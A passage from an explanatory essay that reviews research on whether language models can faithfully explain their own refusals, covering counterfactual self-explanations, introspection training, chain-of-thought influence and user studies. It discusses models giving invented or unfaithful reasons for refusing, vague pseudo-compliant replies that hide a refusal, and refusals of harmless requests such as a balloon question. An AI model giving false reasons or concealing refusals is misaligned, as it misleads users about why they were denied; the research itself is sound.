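The results concern older models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. Whether a model's explanations passed depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model could produce working edits for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. When Madsen and colleagues instead asked it to list the words it needed for its answer, and then blanked them out, it did well on two of the other tasks and badly on film reviews. They concluded that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

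Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, repeated the test with seven somewhat newer models and six datasets. They told each model which new answer its edit should produce, then tested the edited text both in a new conversation and in the one where the model had made the edit. The table shows how often the edit produced the intended answer on three of the datasets, from the worst model to the best.

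| Task | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 42–99% | 32–100% |
| Should this person get a loan, treatment and so on? | 33–90% | 9–90% |
| School maths problems | 0–13% | 17–86% |

One of the maths problems asks for the weight of a parcel, and the correct answer is 16 pounds. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to revise the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed the first quantity from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. When the researchers gave the model its revised problem, it answered 26.

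The last row of the table also shows that testing an explanation in the conversation that produced it can make it look much more accurate than it is. None of the maths edits by one Mistral model worked in a new conversation, but 86% appeared to work in the original one. A user who asks a chatbot what would have changed its answer, and then tries the suggestion in the same conversation, may therefore overestimate the explanation's accuracy.

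Many of the edits that worked were also too big to explain much. For film reviews, the average edit distance was between 42% and 80% of the text's length. An edit that replaces half a review shows that the model can recognize a favourable review, but not which words made it call the original unfavourable.

Neither study included refusals, but the same test is easy to apply to them. If the model refuses a user's balloon question, she could ask it which small rewording it would have answered. If it suggests "inflate", she can try that in a new conversation. As with edits found by automatic search, the new wording has to ask for the same thing. She should also resend the original, in case the refusal happened by chance.

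Passing the test wouldn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself, since most people could also guess that "blow up" caused the refusal. Madsen and colleagues likewise point out that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it decides and when it explains, would pass without any insight into its own workings. This hardly matters to the user when the guess is correct, because it still tells her what to change. It does matter for unusual refusals, where people would guess wrong and only knowledge of this particular model would help.

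### Training a model to predict its own refusals

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can acquire such knowledge by training Qwen3-8B to predict how its behaviour depends on part of its input. In the refusal experiment, that part was an operator's instruction describing the user, such as a line saying that the user helps at a children's homework club. The researchers ran each request with and without the instruction, and a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Comparing the two judgements gave the correct answer to a question of the form "If the instruction were removed, how would the response change?"

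They then trained the model on these questions and answers, using about 14,600 harmless requests and 8,800 harmful ones. The training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term measures the model's error in answering a question $q$ with the correct explanation $e$. The second penalizes ordinary replies $y$ that differ from those of the original model $M_0$, with strength $\lambda$.

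The model's behaviour still drifts somewhat during training, so its explanations can be compared with both its original and its current behaviour. Suppose the original model refused the balloon question with the homework-club instruction and answered it without. An explanation based on that model would be "the response would change to an answer". If the trained model now answers in both cases, the correct explanation is "the response would not change". A model that had only memorized facts about its predecessor would give the outdated explanation. On new requests where the two explanations differed, the explanation from Guo and colleagues' model matched its own current behaviour 63% of the time. On two other tasks, which concerned flattery and deference to the user, the figures were 82% and 79%.

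Without the penalty on drift, the effect disappeared and the model explained its predecessor better than it explained itself. Guo and colleagues think the explanations used in training have to stay roughly correct for the model as it changes, though they report some evidence against this.

They also checked whether the model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict. In the deference task, the model answers multiple-choice questions that contain a hint. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the first trained model's behaviour on this task. The copy did worse than the first model did at explaining itself, which suggests that the first model had some advantage in observing its own behaviour. Also on this task, changes to the activations that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too (a correlation of 0.89, up from 0.20 before training). They didn't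 repeat either check for refusals.

In a case like the toy shop, where the customer can't see the shop's instructions, an assistant with this training might tell her whether it would have answered without them. Its explanations might stay accurate even after an update. When Guo and colleagues mixed in extra training on blunt refusals, the model's explanations changed with its behaviour, although nobody had supplied new explanations.

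However, the model never learned to predict that a response would change to a refusal, because such changes were extremely rare in the data. Safety tuning makes refusals stable across instructions. Overall accuracy hides this gap, because if one case in a hundred changes to a refusal, a model that never predicts the change can still be right 99% of the time. Guo and colleagues report a separate score for responses that changed, but it combines changes to a refusal with changes from a refusal to an answer. They acknowledge that the training needs sufficiently varied behaviour, which is hard to collect for refusals.

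Their labels also seem to rest on one sampled reply per version of a request. If the model refuses a request about half the time, that request's label depends partly on chance. The model was trained only on the effect of removing one instruction, not on which words in the request mattered.

When Guo and colleagues showed the original model a few worked examples, without further training, and then asked it the same kind of question, it gave the right explanation only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks. Larger models may do better, but a small model's explanation of its own refusal deserves little trust, even if it is fluent.

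### The reasoning written before the reply

A reasoning model's chain of thought is more plausibly part of the cause of a refusal, because the model reads it while writing the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much this text determines whether the model refuses. They had four open models write five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They then kept each text fixed and sampled five replies from it, which gives up to 25 replies per request.

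An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Let $s_i$ be the scores of all replies to request $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the scores of those that follow its reasoning text $j$. The researchers compared the spread of all the scores with the average spread after a single text:

$$\sigma[s_i] \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} \sigma[s_{ij}]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $k_i$ the number of reasoning texts. Here are two invented results for the balloon question, each with 15 refusals in 25 replies.

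| Refusals after each of the five texts | Spread of all 25 scores | Average spread after one text |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the reasoning text determines the outcome. In the second, it makes no difference.

Holding the text fixed reduced the spread for many requests in all four models. A small reduction is weak evidence, because groups of five replies vary less than groups of 25 by chance. If a model refused half the time whatever it had written, the spread would still average about 0.43 within groups of five, compared with 0.49 across all 25 replies. But every model had requests that resembled the first row, and chance can't easily explain those. A model that refused half the time regardless of the text would produce five unanimous groups only about once in a million requests.

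This is unusually clean causal evidence. The weights and the request are the same on every run, so if one reasoning text leads to refusals and another to answers, something in the texts must have caused the difference.

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average spread after a fixed text was only 0.003. Its developers trained it to reason about safety policies before replying, which is a reason to expect its reasoning to matter a great deal. But the model refused so often that there was little variation to begin with. The comparison can't show whether reasoning matters for a request that a model refuses on every run. As Yamaguchi and colleagues note, the model may decide while reasoning and still reach the same decision every time.

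These results are most useful for explaining why a model refused a request it had answered a minute earlier. For an ordinary chat model, there is little explanation beyond random sampling. For a reasoning model, the sampling may have produced a different chain of thought, and anyone who has both chains can compare them. If explosives come up in one and a birthday party in the other, that difference is a promising explanation for the refusal.

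The reason a model gives in its chain of thought is only a candidate explanation for its refusal, because the text can determine the outcome even if the reasons stated in it don't. Suppose a chain of thought mentions explosives and ends with "I should decline." The last sentence might be enough to produce the refusal, and the model might have written it even without mentioning explosives. A researcher could check by deleting the mention, having the model rewrite the rest many times, and comparing how often it refuses. This check is worth making because Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning didn't reflect what had decided their answers.

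Reasoning may also affect the reason a model gives the user for refusing. When Li and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of its refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. Other models didn't show the same pattern.

### Whether users benefit from a false reason

People seem to prefer a refusal that comes with a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 questions with prepared replies. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately wrong, and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, and in some groups they included a reason, such as "as I found conflicting information".

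When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. People who had seen explained refusals also viewed AI refusals less negatively at the end, though this was an exploratory measure, and their overall opinion of the system was no better. Participants were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

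The researchers in this experiment rotated two stated reasons among the questions, so the reasons didn't describe anything a model had done. No model had looked for information and found it conflicting, for example. The rise in satisfaction therefore can't have depended on the reasons being faithful.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found a similar result for requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. They had GPT-4o write five kinds of reply to each request, including a flat refusal and a refusal with a reason, and 480 people rated them. The explained refusals were rated higher than the flat ones. They were also rated slightly higher than refusals that offered a related topic instead, particularly on transparency, which the researchers define as openness in decision-making. However, GPT-4o wrote the reasons because it was instructed to, so they did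 not explain an actual decision to refuse.

Of the replies that withheld what they had asked for, participants preferred one that was even less open, a vague reply that seemed cooperative, gave only general information and never mentioned refusing. Zheng and colleagues call this partial compliance, but it is closer to what Kim and Kim call pseudo-compliance. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. If developers train models on preferences like these, they may reward reasons that sound good, or replies that hide the refusal, whether or not the user learns anything true. However, the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked the vague reply last, so the preferences actually used in training may differ from those of the participants.

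People may still care whether a reason is true. The participants in both studies had no way to find out, and nobody asked how they would feel about an invented reason. They also had no chance to act on what they read, which is when a false reason should do the most harm. Someone who believes that the model refused because balloons are dangerous may give up, or explain that the balloon is for a party. She would do better to write "inflate" if the phrase "blow up" caused the refusal, or to ask somewhere else if the toy shop's instructions did.

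An experiment could test this with harmless questions that a model refuses because of one phrase. Researchers would first confirm the cause by rewording the questions. Half the participants would then read a refusal that names the phrase, and the other half would read an equally polite refusal that gives a plausible but false reason. All participants could then try again. If both groups were equally satisfied with the refusal but the first group got an answer more often, satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.
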